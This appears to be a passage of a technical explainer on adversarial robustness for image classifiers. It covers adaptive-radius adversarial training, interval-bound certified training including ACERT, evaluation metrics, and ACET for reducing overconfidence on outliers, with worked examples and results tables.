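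Cross-class features such as wheels help the network rule out the other eight classes, but they also raise the score of the wrong vehicle, which an attacker can exploit. The training label for an automobile gives the truck class a target probability of zero, so any score for truck adds to the loss. Early in training the loss is large, and learning about wheels reduces it. Later, the network can reduce it further only by relying less on wheels and more on features such as the shape of a car's roof, along with details memorised from individual training images. This makes the network less reliable on new images. A larger radius lets the attacker raise the truck score further, so training pushes the network harder to stop using the shared features.

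To test this account, Wei and colleagues measured how much each feature in the network's last layer contributes to the score of each class. They averaged these contributions over adversarial test images of the class and compared pairs of classes with the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of contributions are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. In an invented example, wheels, a car roof and a cargo bed contribute 2, 2 and 0 to the automobile score and 2, 0 and 2 to the truck score, so the similarity is 4/8, or 0.5. If the contributions change to 0.5, 3 and 0 for automobile and 0.5, 0 and 3 for truck, the similarity falls to about 0.03. In the trained network, the total similarity across all pairs of classes rose until robust accuracy peaked, and the similarity had fallen considerably by the end of training.

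They found the same pattern with other datasets, architectures and norms. The pattern is also consistent with the benefits of training with softer labels from a second network. These labels might give a picture of an automobile a small probability of being a truck, so they penalise shared features less heavily. Wei and colleagues cite an improvement in robust accuracy from 41% to 48% with this technique, and in their own experiment the similarity between classes hardly changed between the best and the final network.

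Most of this evidence is correlational. Robust accuracy and the use of shared features fall together, but memorisation of the training images could contribute to both, and the supporting theorem concerns a simplified model of the data. The dependence on the radius was observed directly and doesn't rely on the explanation. Comparing the final networks from long training runs at 2/255 and 8/255 would therefore put the larger radius at a disadvantage, because the network trained at 8/255 has lost more of its peak robustness. Comparing the best version of each network, chosen on separate validation images, avoids this.

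## Radii fitted to each example and adaptive certified training

Adaptive methods give each training example its own radius and revise it as the network learns. Instance-adaptive training and MMA training estimate this radius with attacks, while ACERT computes it with a proof. Radii for real images are in the l-infinity norm unless another norm is given.

### The argument for adaptive radii

Images lie at different distances from the class boundaries, so one radius cannot suit them all. Suppose that images are points on a line, with one class below zero and the other above it, and that the training examples are at −5, −0.5, 0.4 and 6. A ball of radius 1 around the example at −0.5 extends from −1.5 to 0.5 and includes the example at 0.4, which belongs to the other class. The balls around these two examples overlap, so no classifier can be right throughout both. For the example at −5, a radius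 of 1 is much smaller than it could be, since a classifier could be right up to a distance of 5. Radii of 5, 0.5, 0.4 and 6 would reach the boundary without crossing it.

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that CIFAR-10 has the same problem at a radius of 8/255. In their example, the ball around a training image of a bird also contains images of deer. Those deer images are not in the training set, but a network trained to label the whole ball as "bird" will misclassify similar ones at test time. On this view, 8/255 is too large for some images, which lowers clean accuracy, and smaller than necessary for others, where the network could be made robust to larger perturbations.

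The argument is about an example's distance to the boundary between the true classes, which cannot be measured during training. Adaptive methods instead measure the distance to the current network's boundary. Ordinary networks fail under imperceptible changes, which shows that the two distances can be very different.

### Instance-adaptive training and MMA training

The method of Balaji and colleagues stores a radius for every training image. It revises the radius on each pass through the data:

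1. Run PGD at the stored radius plus a small increment γ. If the network still gives the right answer, choose this larger radius.
2. Otherwise, run PGD at the stored radius. If the network gives the right answer, choose the stored radius.
3. If the network fails there too, choose the stored radius minus γ.
4. Move the stored radius a fraction β of the way towards the chosen one.

For example, with a stored radius of 8/255, an increment of 2/255 and β = 0.1, an image that the network still classifies correctly under PGD at 10/255 gets a new radius of 8.2/255. The network then trains on a PGD example at the new radius. If the network misclassifies an image even without an attack, it trains on the unaltered image.

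The table compares this method with fixed-radius training at 8/255. Each entry gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Data and network | Fixed radius | Adaptive radii |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 83.20% / 42.36% | 87.26% / 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 86.85% / 44.84% | 91.34% / 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, 18 layers | 55.11% / 19.91% | 63.90% / 17.11% |
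| CIFAR-100, wide network | 59.58% / 25.49% | 68.80% / 24.36% |

Clean accuracy rose by four to nine points, while robust accuracy changed by between −2.8 and +1.7 points. A smaller fixed radius would also raise clean accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues trained more networks at each fixed radius from 1/255 to 8/255. Their adaptive networks had a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of these fixed-radius networks. The robust accuracies may be too high because they were measured before AutoAttack existed.

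The ImageNet experiment is harder to interpret because it has only one fixed radius, 16/255, for comparison. The table gives results for a 50-layer network. The attacker tries to make the network predict one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any wrong answer.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius of 16/255 | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
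| Adaptive radii | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |

The adaptive network is about 12 points better on clean images and 13 points worse at 16/255. A network trained at a smaller fixed radius could show the same pattern, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of fitting radii to images from the effect of using smaller radii on average.

Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, *MMA Training*, 2018) sets each image's radius to its margin, which is its distance from the network's decision boundary. For each image, the method looks for the shortest change that makes the network wrong, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that point. This pushes the boundary away from the image, so the next search has to go further. If the shortest successful change to an image is 3/255, the network trains on it at radius 3/255, and the radius grows only as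 the margin does.

Ding and colleagues show that lowering the loss at the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification increases the margin. They also find that fixed-radius training maximises either a lower or an upper bound on the margin. Their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 support the method.

### Hard examples and self-set targets

One objection is that the network's own performance determines the radius it is trained on. If it does badly on an image, the image gets a small radius, and training then requires little robustness around that image. The network could therefore fail to improve on hard examples.

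Both methods have some protection against this. Instance-adaptive training tries a larger radius on every pass, and MMA training pushes the boundary outwards even when it is close. The test radius is also the same for every image, so lowering the training radii does not by itself improve robust accuracy. Balaji and colleagues inspected some training images and found that many with small radii were ambiguous, and that perturbations of 16/255 visibly changed their class. Images with large radii kept a clear class under the same perturbations. This suggests that the radii partly reflect the images themselves.

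The radii also depend on the network's history. At the start of training, predictions are close to random, so almost every attack succeeds and the radii shrink quickly. Balaji and colleagues therefore begin with about ten passes over the training data at one fixed radius. Without this warm-up, their 18-layer CIFAR-10 network finished with 89.62% clean accuracy and 38.08% robust accuracy, compared with 87.26% and 41.16% with it. The images and the update rule were the same, so the early failures must have had a lasting effect. A small radius can therefore reflect a weakness in the network as well as an ambiguity in the image.

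### One network for many radii

A radius can also vary with the expected attack. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, built a network that takes the radius as a second input, next to the image. A small added component turns the radius into a scale Γ and a shift B for each channel of the network's internal features F(x), which become

(1 + Γ(ε)) · F(x) + B(ε)

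The rest of the network is the same at every radius, and the added component increases the number of parameters by 4.6%. Training draws radii at random from 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, zero had a probability of 3/7 and each of the other radii had a probability of 1/7.

For comparison, Hou and Liu trained five ordinary 18-layer networks, one at each radius. For each test radius, the table shows the best result among these five and the result of the single conditional network, which receives the correct test radius as its input.

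| Network and attack | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five, PGD | 95.09% | 86.80% | 79.28% | 65.71% | 43.10% |
| Conditional, PGD | 93.85% | 87.46% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% |
| Best of five, AutoAttack | 95.09% | 83.65% | 75.03% | 56.97% | 31.29% |
| Conditional, AutoAttack | 93.85% | 84.25% | 73.92% | 54.66% | 25.28% |

Under 20-step PGD, the conditional network beats the best ordinary network at every radius except zero. Under AutoAttack, it leads only at 1/255 and trails by six points at 8/255. With a wider network, the gap at 8/255 grows to 13 points (24.47% against 37.51%). These figures contradict Hou and Liu's claim that their network matches or beats the best fixed-radius network at every test radius under all three attacks they tried. Replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowers accuracy at 8/255 by 20 points for the conditional network and 12 for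 the best ordinary network, so PGD misses more adversarial examples on the conditional network.

Someone must also set the network's radius to match the expected attack. With the radius set to zero, its clean accuracy is 93.85%, but its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 is only 11.68%. With the radius set to 8/255, these figures are 87.44% and 45.16%. The first and last figures in its PGD row therefore come from different settings, and a defender who doesn't know whether an attack is coming cannot get both accuracies. Hou and Liu leave estimating the radius to future work.

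### Interval bound propagation

The adaptive methods described so far rely on attacks and give no guarantee. Certified training replaces the attack with a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The most widely used bound comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes intervals through the network.

Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden neurons, each of which feeds directly into the score of one class:

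wrong score = ReLU(6x)

right score = ReLU(4x + 1.6)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. At x = 0.5, the wrong score is 3 and the right score is 3.6, so the margin (the wrong score minus the right one) is −0.6 and the network classifies the input correctly.

If the attacker can change x by up to 0.1, x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Then 6x lies between 2.4 and 3.6, and 4x + 1.6 lies between 3.2 and 4.0. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so it leaves both intervals unchanged. IBP then subtracts the lowest possible score for the right class from the highest possible score for the wrong class, which gives 3.6 − 3.2 = 0.4. Because this is above zero, IBP cannot prove that the prediction stays correct.

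In fact, the network is safe. The wrong score reaches 3.6 only when x = 0.6, where the right score is 4.0. The right score falls to 3.2 only when x = 0.4, where the wrong score is 2.4. IBP has combined two worst cases that cannot happen together, because it does not keep track of the fact that both scores depend on the same x. The true margin is 2x − 1.6, which stays negative until x = 0.8, so the true safe radius is 0.3. The IBP bound for a radius ε is

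(3 + 6ε) − (3.6 − 4ε) = −0.6 + 10ε

This reaches zero at ε = 0.06, which is one-fifth of the true radius.

For a fully connected layer with weights W and biases b, an input interval with centre c and half-width r becomes an interval with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values make the bounds loose. In the example, the weights 6 and 4 largely cancel, so the true margin changes by only 2 for each unit of x, but IBP adds them to get 10. Later layers widen the intervals further, and Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) note in *CTBENCH* that the error grows exponentially with the network's depth.

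### Why loose bounds over-regularise

A network trained on IBP bounds can lower its loss by becoming easier to analyse as well as by becoming more robust. In the example, a network with a wrong score of 2x and a right score of 1.6 would have the same margin at every x above zero, and IBP would prove the full radius of 0.3. Simplifying the weights does no harm here, but a large network may need combinations of features that partly cancel to tell similar classes apart. IBP penalises these combinations even when no attacker could exploit them, so training shrinks weights and switches neurons off. Mao and colleagues find that fewer neurons are active in certified networks.

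In experiments with a standard seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 91.27% clean accuracy. PGD training at 8/255 gave 78.71% clean accuracy and 35.93% robust accuracy, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. IBP training gave 48.51% clean accuracy and 35.28% certified accuracy. The IBP network was therefore about as robust as the PGD network, and its robustness could be proved, but its clean accuracy was 30 points lower.

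Newer methods use looser training losses to reduce this drop in accuracy. SABR first runs PGD and then propagates only a small box around the point it finds, instead of the whole ball. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of the PGD and IBP losses. Neither method's loss is an upper bound on the worst case, so a separate verifier must provide the proof after training. At 2/255, Mao and colleagues measured 67.49% clean and 55.99% certified accuracy for IBP, compared with 77.86% and 63.61% for SABR and 78.82% and 64.41% for MTL-IBP. At 8/255 the improvement was much smaller. MTL-IBP reached 54.28% clean accuracy, about six points more than IBP, with almost the same certified accuracy.

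### How ACERT chooses each radius

SABR and MTL-IBP still use the same nominal radius for every image. ACERT keeps the IBP bound and varies the radius instead. Nurlanov and colleagues define the certified margin R(ε) of an image as the highest upper bound among the wrong classes minus the lower bound of the right class, with all bounds computed by IBP at radius ε. A wider input interval cannot make any later interval narrower, so R(ε) never falls as ε rises. It also changes continuously, without jumps. These two properties are enough to define a unique certified radius for each image:

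- If R(0) is zero or more, the network does not classify even the unaltered image correctly, and the radius is 0.
- If R is still negative at a preset cap, ε_max, the radius is ε_max.
- Otherwise, the radius is the smallest ε at which R(ε) = 0.

In the small network above, R(ε) = −0.6 + 10ε and the certified radius is 0.06. The cap of 0.4 that Nurlanov and colleagues use for MNIST leaves this radius unchanged. Their cap for CIFAR-10 is smaller, at 8.8/255, and would reduce it to about 0.035.

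In a real network, R(ε) is a complicated curve, so ACERT finds the root numerically with a standard routine called BrentQ. The routine keeps an interval that contains the root, estimates from the values already computed where the curve crosses zero, and halves the interval instead if the estimates are poor. For the small network, R is −0.6 at 0 and 3.4 at 0.4. A straight line between these points crosses zero at 0.4 × 0.6/4.0 = 0.06, so the first estimate is exact. On real networks, two to four iterations usually give a precise answer, and two are enough for training. The extra bounds make each training step about 3.3 times as long as in ordinary IBP training, but total running time on CIFAR-10, including validation, rose only from 6.1 to 7.2 hours.

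Training should enlarge the certified radius, but the radius is the output of a search and has no explicit formula. The implicit function theorem gives its gradient anyway. Let E be the certified radius and θ the network's weights. R(θ, E(θ)) is zero by definition, and must remain zero when the weights change slightly. Differentiating gives

∂R/∂θ + (∂R/∂ε) · (dE/dθ) = 0

and therefore

dE/dθ = −(∂R/∂θ) / (∂R/∂ε)

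The denominator is positive when R is strictly increasing, so a change in the weights that lowers the certified margin at the current radius enlarges the radius. In the small network, ∂R/∂ε is 10. Raising the bias of the right score from 1.6 to 1.61 lowers R by 0.01, so the formula predicts that the radius will grow by 0.01/10, or 0.001. Solving −0.61 + 10ε = 0 gives a new radius of 0.061, which confirms the prediction.

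In practice, ACERT minimises the cross-entropy loss on the worst-case IBP scores at each image's certified radius. It combines this robust loss with the ordinary loss on unaltered images:

loss = κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (robust loss)

The weight κ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value puts more emphasis on clean accuracy.

This loss partly answers the objection about self-set targets. At the root, the worst-case score of the right class equals that of a rival class, so the right class has a probability of at most one half and the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Minimizing the loss therefore always favors enlarging a radius that is below the cap. Misclassified images have a radius of zero, so they contribute an ordinary loss even when κ is 0. As in instance-adaptive training, the network is not trained for robustness on these images until it classifies them correctly.

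The method still needs a schedule. Nurlanov and colleagues raise the cap gradually from zero during the first 80 of 200 passes through CIFAR-10. Without this, clean accuracy at κ = 0 fell from 62.21% to 52.65%. They suggest that images with large certified radii over-regularise the network early in training, even though the network itself determines those radii.

### ACERT compared with FastIBP

The main baseline is FastIBP, a version of IBP training from 2021 with better initialisation and a shorter schedule. It uses the same radius for every image and raises it during training. Nurlanov and colleagues compare the methods by their average certified radius as a share of the cap. If the cap is 8/255 and four test images have certified radii of 0, 2/255, 8/255 and 8/255, the average is 4.5/255, or 56% of the cap.

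They varied κ to trace a curve of clean accuracy against average certified radius for each method. At 75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, ACERT had an average certified radius of 18% of the cap, compared with 9% for FastIBP. On TinyImageNet (200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel photographs), with a cap of 1/255, the averages at 38% clean accuracy were 14% and 7%. ACERT's average radius was about twice FastIBP's on both datasets, but the radii are small, at about 1.6/255 and 0.8/255 on CIFAR-10.

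The advantage is smaller at other points on the curves. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for κ = 0 and for the κ that gave each method its best overall score.

| Method | κ | Clean accuracy | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastIBP | 0 | 48.94% | 41.23% | 34.97% |
| FastIBP | 0.8 | 62.84% | 40.70% | 23.71% |
| ACERT | 0 | 62.21% | 41.80% | 26.61% |
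| ACERT | 0.25 | 64.63% | 41.20% | 24.41% |

At κ = 0, ACERT has 13 points more clean accuracy than FastIBP and a slightly larger average radius. But just raising κ to 0.8 gives FastIBP 14 more points of clean accuracy and hardly changes its average radius. Compared with this tuned FastIBP, ACERT with κ = 0 has 0.6 points less clean accuracy, an average radius 1.1 points larger and 2.9 points more certified accuracy at 8/255. For someone who needs guarantees at 8/255 and can accept low clean accuracy, FastIBP with κ = 0 is still the best of the four by more than eight points.

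ACERT-fast, a simplified variant, helps to explain where ACERT's gains come from. It gives misclassified images a radius of zero and all other images the current cap, without searching for roots. At κ = 0 it reached 54.35% clean accuracy, so about two-fifths of ACERT's improvement over FastIBP came from not requiring robustness around images that the network already misclassifies. Its average certified radius was 42.37%, slightly larger than full ACERT's.

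These results come from the 2023 workshop paper. Nurlanov and colleagues published the conference version in 2024 at ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference. In its abstract, they no longer mention the doubling. They claim better trade-off curves and improved clean accuracy for provably robust networks, and link to public code. Omitting the figure from the abstract does not retract it, but the more modest wording fits the results in the table better.

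### Tuning and the older certified methods

The effect of κ on FastIBP is part of a wider problem. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that most studies compare methods at a single setting, often with poorly tuned baselines. They compare Pareto fronts instead. A setting is on a method's front if no other setting found for that method improves clean or certified accuracy without reducing the other. For each method and benchmark, they ran 300 training trials with an automatic search over κ, the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the training radius and other settings.

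The table compares published results for two older methods with settings from the new fronts. The published IBP results come from FastIBP. CROWN-IBP is a 2020 method that combines intervals with tighter linear bounds. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Benchmark and method | Published | Retuned |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 71.40% / 55.54% |
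| CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 76.78% / 59.86% |
| CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP | 48.94% / 34.97% | 52.59% / 35.09% |
| CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN-IBP | 46.29% / 33.38% | 55.11% / 33.77% |
| TinyImageNet at 1/255, IBP | 25.92% / 17.87% | 34.24% / 20.79% |

Both older methods improve on both measures. At 8/255, IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all contribute to the combined front, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. The weight κ was among the most important settings for the older methods. The training radius also mattered, since IBP had higher certified accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 1/255 on TinyImageNet when it was trained at a larger radius than the test radius.

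The retuned figures are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using the test images, which is common in the field but which they describe as clearly problematic. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate validation images, the fronts were almost always worse.

The six methods they tested did not include ACERT, and neither does the CTBENCH benchmark, so the retuning doesn't directly confirm or refute ACERT's advantage. It does raise doubts about the baseline ACERT was compared with. Nurlanov and colleagues tuned κ for FastIBP, which many earlier comparisons did not do, but otherwise used its published settings. On TinyImageNet, ACERT with its best κ had 32.66% clean and 12.42% certified accuracy, and retuned IBP is higher on both. Part of the gap in certified accuracy comes from the verifier, since Nurlanov and colleagues used only IBP, while Kaulen and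 colleagues used a much stronger verifier with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

The search by Kaulen and colleagues also left out the region where ACERT did best, because it required at least 25% certified accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. ACERT with κ = 0.25 already falls just below this limit at 64.63% clean accuracy, and certified accuracy is probably well below it at 75% clean accuracy, where ACERT was compared with FastIBP. A fair test would tune ACERT and IBP with equal effort, use the same verifier for both, and include settings with high clean accuracy.

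### Average certified radius as a metric

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, criticise the average certified radius in a different setting. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If this class wins with probability p, the smoothed classifier is provably constant within an l2 radius of

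σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution used earlier. The radius grows without limit as p approaches 1. A classifier that always outputs "frog" has p = 1 everywhere, so with enough noise samples, one can certify an arbitrarily large radius around every frog image. Its average certified radius can then exceed any given value, although it misclassifies every image that isn't a frog.

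The formula also rewards improvements on easy images far more than on hard ones. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another image. Sun and colleagues found that training methods with higher average radii than plain Gaussian-noise training did worse than it on hard images. They then discarded hard images during training, gave easy ones more weight and chose the noise adversarially. This produced a record average radius on CIFAR-10, although they did not try to make the model robust on the full range of images.

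Their theorem does not apply directly to ACERT, whose radii come from intervals and are capped at ε_max. With this cap, a classifier that always predicts "frog" would have an average certified radius of exactly 10% of ε_max on CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the test images are frogs. This is more than the 9% that FastIBP achieves at 75% clean accuracy. The average radius is therefore a poor measure on its own even with a cap, and comparisons at equal clean accuracy are more informative.

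Nurlanov and colleagues combine the two quantities in their Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff (ART) score:

ART = √(clean accuracy × average certified radius)

The constant classifier has an ART score of √(10 × 10) = 10, while FastIBP at 75% clean accuracy scores √(75 × 9), or about 26. With the best κ for each method, the CIFAR-10 scores are 51.58 for ACERT and 50.49 for FastIBP. Increasing clean accuracy raises the ART score as much as increasing the average radius by the same proportion, which may not match what a user needs.

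Averaging also hides how robustness is spread across images. The average certified radius is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against test radius, and curves with different shapes can have the same area. At κ = 0, ACERT and FastIBP have almost equal averages, but ACERT certifies more images at small radii and fewer at 8/255. This is roughly the opposite of what Sun and colleagues found in randomized smoothing, where the gains went to images that were already easy. It suggests that ACERT's adaptive radii are no worse for hard images than a fixed radius is, although curves for the whole test set cannot show which individual images gained or lost.

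## ACET: training for low confidence around unfamiliar inputs

Fixed-radius and adaptive training search for adversarial examples near images that belong to one of the classes. ACET instead searches near out-distribution inputs, or outliers, for points where the network is most confident, and trains the network to be less confident there. Hein and colleagues presented ACET at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2019, along with a proof that a large family of networks becomes almost certain of some class far from the training data. Radii are measured in the l-infinity norm, with image values between 0 and 1.

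### Why ReLU networks become overconfident

The theorem is about ReLU networks, whose layers are linear apart from ReLU functions and pooling. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, its scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

f(x) = Vx + a

The matrix V has one row v_k for each class k, and both V and a differ from region to region. The theorem's condition is that no region has a V with two identical rows. Then for almost any input x, the network's confidence at αx approaches 100% as the scale α grows. The proof by Hein and colleagues has five steps:

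1. As α grows, αx moves along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so a line that has left a region cannot enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually stays in one of them.
2. In that last region, the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k.
3. Because the rows of V differ, one class has the largest value of v_k · x for almost every x. The exceptions are inputs where two classes tie, and these have zero volume.
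4. The lead of this class over any other class l is α(v_k − v_l) · x + (a_k − a_l). The first part grows in proportion to α and the second is constant, so the lead grows without limit.
5. The confidence is 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−lead)), with one term in the sum for each other class. Every term shrinks to zero, so the confidence approaches 1.

For example, suppose a network has a single input x and two classes:

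frog score = 2 · ReLU(x − 3)

ship score = ReLU(x)

| x | Frog score | Ship score | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Ship | 73.1% |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | Ship | 95.3% |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | Tie | 50% |
| 8 | 10 | 8 | Frog | 88.1% |
| 16 | 26 | 16 | Frog | 99.995% |

Confidence can fall along the way, as it does between 3 and 6. But every input above 3 is in the last region, where the frog score leads by x − 6, so confidence rises towards 100% once x passes 6. If all the training data lay between 0 and 5, it would provide no evidence about an input of 16.

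The condition fails for negative inputs. Both scores are zero however large the input is, so the rows of V are identical and the confidence stays at 50%. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows very unlikely in a normally trained network, and they know of no way to train a network to have them.

Adjusting the softmax doesn't solve the problem. A common correction for overconfidence divides all the scores by a constant, called the temperature. With a temperature of 10, the example network reaches 99.9% confidence at an input of about 75 instead of 13. This overconfidence depends on the architecture, though. In a radial basis function network, each score is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. The bumps fade to zero far from the data, so the scores become equal and the confidence falls to 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

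### Why the theorem does not cover images

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but image values cannot exceed 1. Doubling a value of 0.6 gives 1.2, which no valid image contains. A ReLU network could therefore satisfy the theorem and still have low confidence on every valid image that shows none of its classes.

Ordinary networks are also overconfident on valid images. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network whose average confidence was 94.9% on test images, 82.5% on blurred random noise and 80.0% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The theorem does not explain these figures, but the bounded range makes a remedy possible because training can cover it with examples the network should not recognise.

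### CEDA and outlier exposure

The simpler of the two methods that Hein and colleagues propose is Confidence Enhancing Data Augmentation (CEDA), which adds noise images to training and penalises confidence on them:

loss = average of L(f(x), y) + λ · average of log conf(z)

Here x is a training image with label y, L is the cross-entropy loss, z is a noise image, and conf(z) is the highest probability the network gives to any class. With ten classes, the second term is lowest, at ln 0.1 or about −2.30, when every class has a probability of 10%. It rises to about −0.01 at a confidence of 99%.

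Hein and colleagues make half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images, and the other half by choosing every value at random. They then blur all the noise images so that neighbouring pixels are similar, and stretch the contrast back to the full range. With λ = 1, half of each training batch is noise.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich developed outlier exposure at about the same time. It uses a large collection of real photographs as outliers. Its loss is slightly different, the cross-entropy between the network's output and equal probabilities for all classes. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, note that both losses have their minimum at equal probabilities and that the difference is usually minor. The choice of outliers matters more. Noise requires no assumption about which inputs the network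 will receive later, while photographs are closer to the images on which it is likely to be overconfident.

### The inner maximisation in ACET

CEDA lowers confidence at the noise images themselves, but a small change can raise it again. ACET therefore replaces each noise image with the worst point in a ball around it:

loss = average of L(f(x), y) + λ · average of max_{‖u − z‖_∞ ≤ ε} log conf(u)

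The first term is the ordinary loss on unaltered training images. PGD searches for the point u with the highest confidence, and the update lowers the confidence there. The search has no correct label to move away from, so it can raise the probability of any class.

Hein and colleagues used a radius of 0.3 on every dataset, with 40 PGD steps of 0.0075, so a value that moves in the same direction at every step just reaches the edge of the ball. This radius is more than nine times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Ordinary adversarial training could not use it, because its clean accuracy is already very low at 24/255, less than a third of 0.3.

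The radius can be so large because the ball around a noise image contains almost no images of a real class. In unblurred noise, each value is random between 0 and 1 and has at most a 60% chance of lying within 0.3 of the corresponding value in a given photograph. The photograph is in the ball only if all 3,072 values are that close, which has a probability of at most 0.6^3072, or about 10^−681. Blurring raises this probability by making neighbouring values depend on each other, but Hein and colleagues saw no resemblance to CIFAR-10 images in their noise, even after PGD had altered it. The two parts of the loss therefore rarely conflict on the same image.

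This argument depends on the outliers being noise. A photograph of a wolf lies much closer to photographs of dogs than noise does, so a large ball around it could contain images that the network should recognise. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained ACET with real photographs as outliers, they reduced the radius for CIFAR-10 to 0.01.

### The original results

ACET hardly changed the test error. On CIFAR-10, the error was 8.87% with both ordinary training and CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET. On the other three datasets, ACET's error was within 0.3 percentage points of ordinary training's.

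The table gives the average confidence of each CIFAR-10 network, followed by the AUC, which is the probability that a random CIFAR-10 test image receives higher confidence than a random image from the row. An AUC of 1 means that every test image receives higher confidence than every image in the row, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means the reverse of 1.

| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
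|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 / 0.850 | 0.327 / 0.978 | 0.263 / 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 / 0.856 | 0.761 / 0.850 | 0.764 / 0.852 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.738 / 0.872 | 0.735 / 0.864 | 0.745 / 0.858 |
| ImageNet, similar classes removed | 0.757 / 0.858 | 0.749 / 0.853 | 0.744 / 0.859 |
| Noise | 0.825 / 0.827 | 0.100 / 1.000 | 0.100 / 1.000 |
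| Adversarial noise | 1.000 / 0.035 | 0.985 / 0.032 | 0.112 / 0.999 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 images | 1.000 / 0.034 | 1.000 / 0.014 | 0.633 / 0.512 |

The row for adversarial noise shows the effect of the inner maximisation. Hein and colleagues made these images with the training radius of 0.3 but ran PGD for 200 steps instead of 40. The attack raised CEDA's confidence from the lowest possible value on unaltered noise to 98.5%, while ACET's confidence reached only 11.2%.

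Neither CEDA nor ACET helped with photographs of other objects. The results for CIFAR-100, classrooms and ImageNet were almost the same for all three networks, and ACET was slightly worse than ordinary training on classrooms. Results on house numbers improved a great deal, but CEDA alone achieved nearly all of that gain. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce on images structured like the training data. Networks trained on digits benefited more. For a network trained on SVHN, ACET reduced the average confidence on photographs of classrooms from 72.2% to 14.8%.

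On MNIST, CEDA's average confidence on adversarial noise was 10.2%, slightly better than ACET's 16.2%. The attack may have been too weak to show CEDA's true confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that CEDA looked much more robust when they left out transfer attacks, which start from altered images that had worked against other networks.

The last row of the table covers CIFAR-10 test images attacked within a radius of 0.1. ACET's AUC on these images is 0.512, about what guessing would give. Hein and colleagues present its lower confidence on them as a useful side effect, since ACET never trained on such images. At a threshold that accepts 95% of clean test images, however, ACET accepted 59% of the attacked ones. Given the low AUC, most of those accepted images must have had higher confidence than a typical clean image. On CIFAR-100 the AUC for attacked images was 0.267, well below chance.

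### The scaling experiment

Hein and colleagues also tested the theorem directly. They scaled up random noise images until each network was 99.9% confident, and recorded the median scaling factor over 10,000 trials. They then clipped the scaled images to the valid range and counted how often the confidence was above 95%.

| Training data | Scale, ordinary | Scale, ACET | Overconfident after clipping, ordinary | Overconfident after clipping, ACET |
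|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10^15 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

As the theorem predicts, ACET could postpone the overconfidence but not remove it. It did not even postpone it on CIFAR-100.

The clipped images are harder to compare because the two networks usually received different ones. Clipping sets about 88% of the values to 1 at a scale of 8.1 and about 98% at 45.3, so the ACET network for CIFAR-10 mostly received nearly white images. CIFAR-100 gives the fairest comparison because the median scales for the two networks are equal. On that dataset, the share of overconfident predictions fell from 99.8% to zero, which suggests that ACET changes the network's behaviour on valid images even where it has no effect on inputs far outside the valid range.

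### What ACET does not protect

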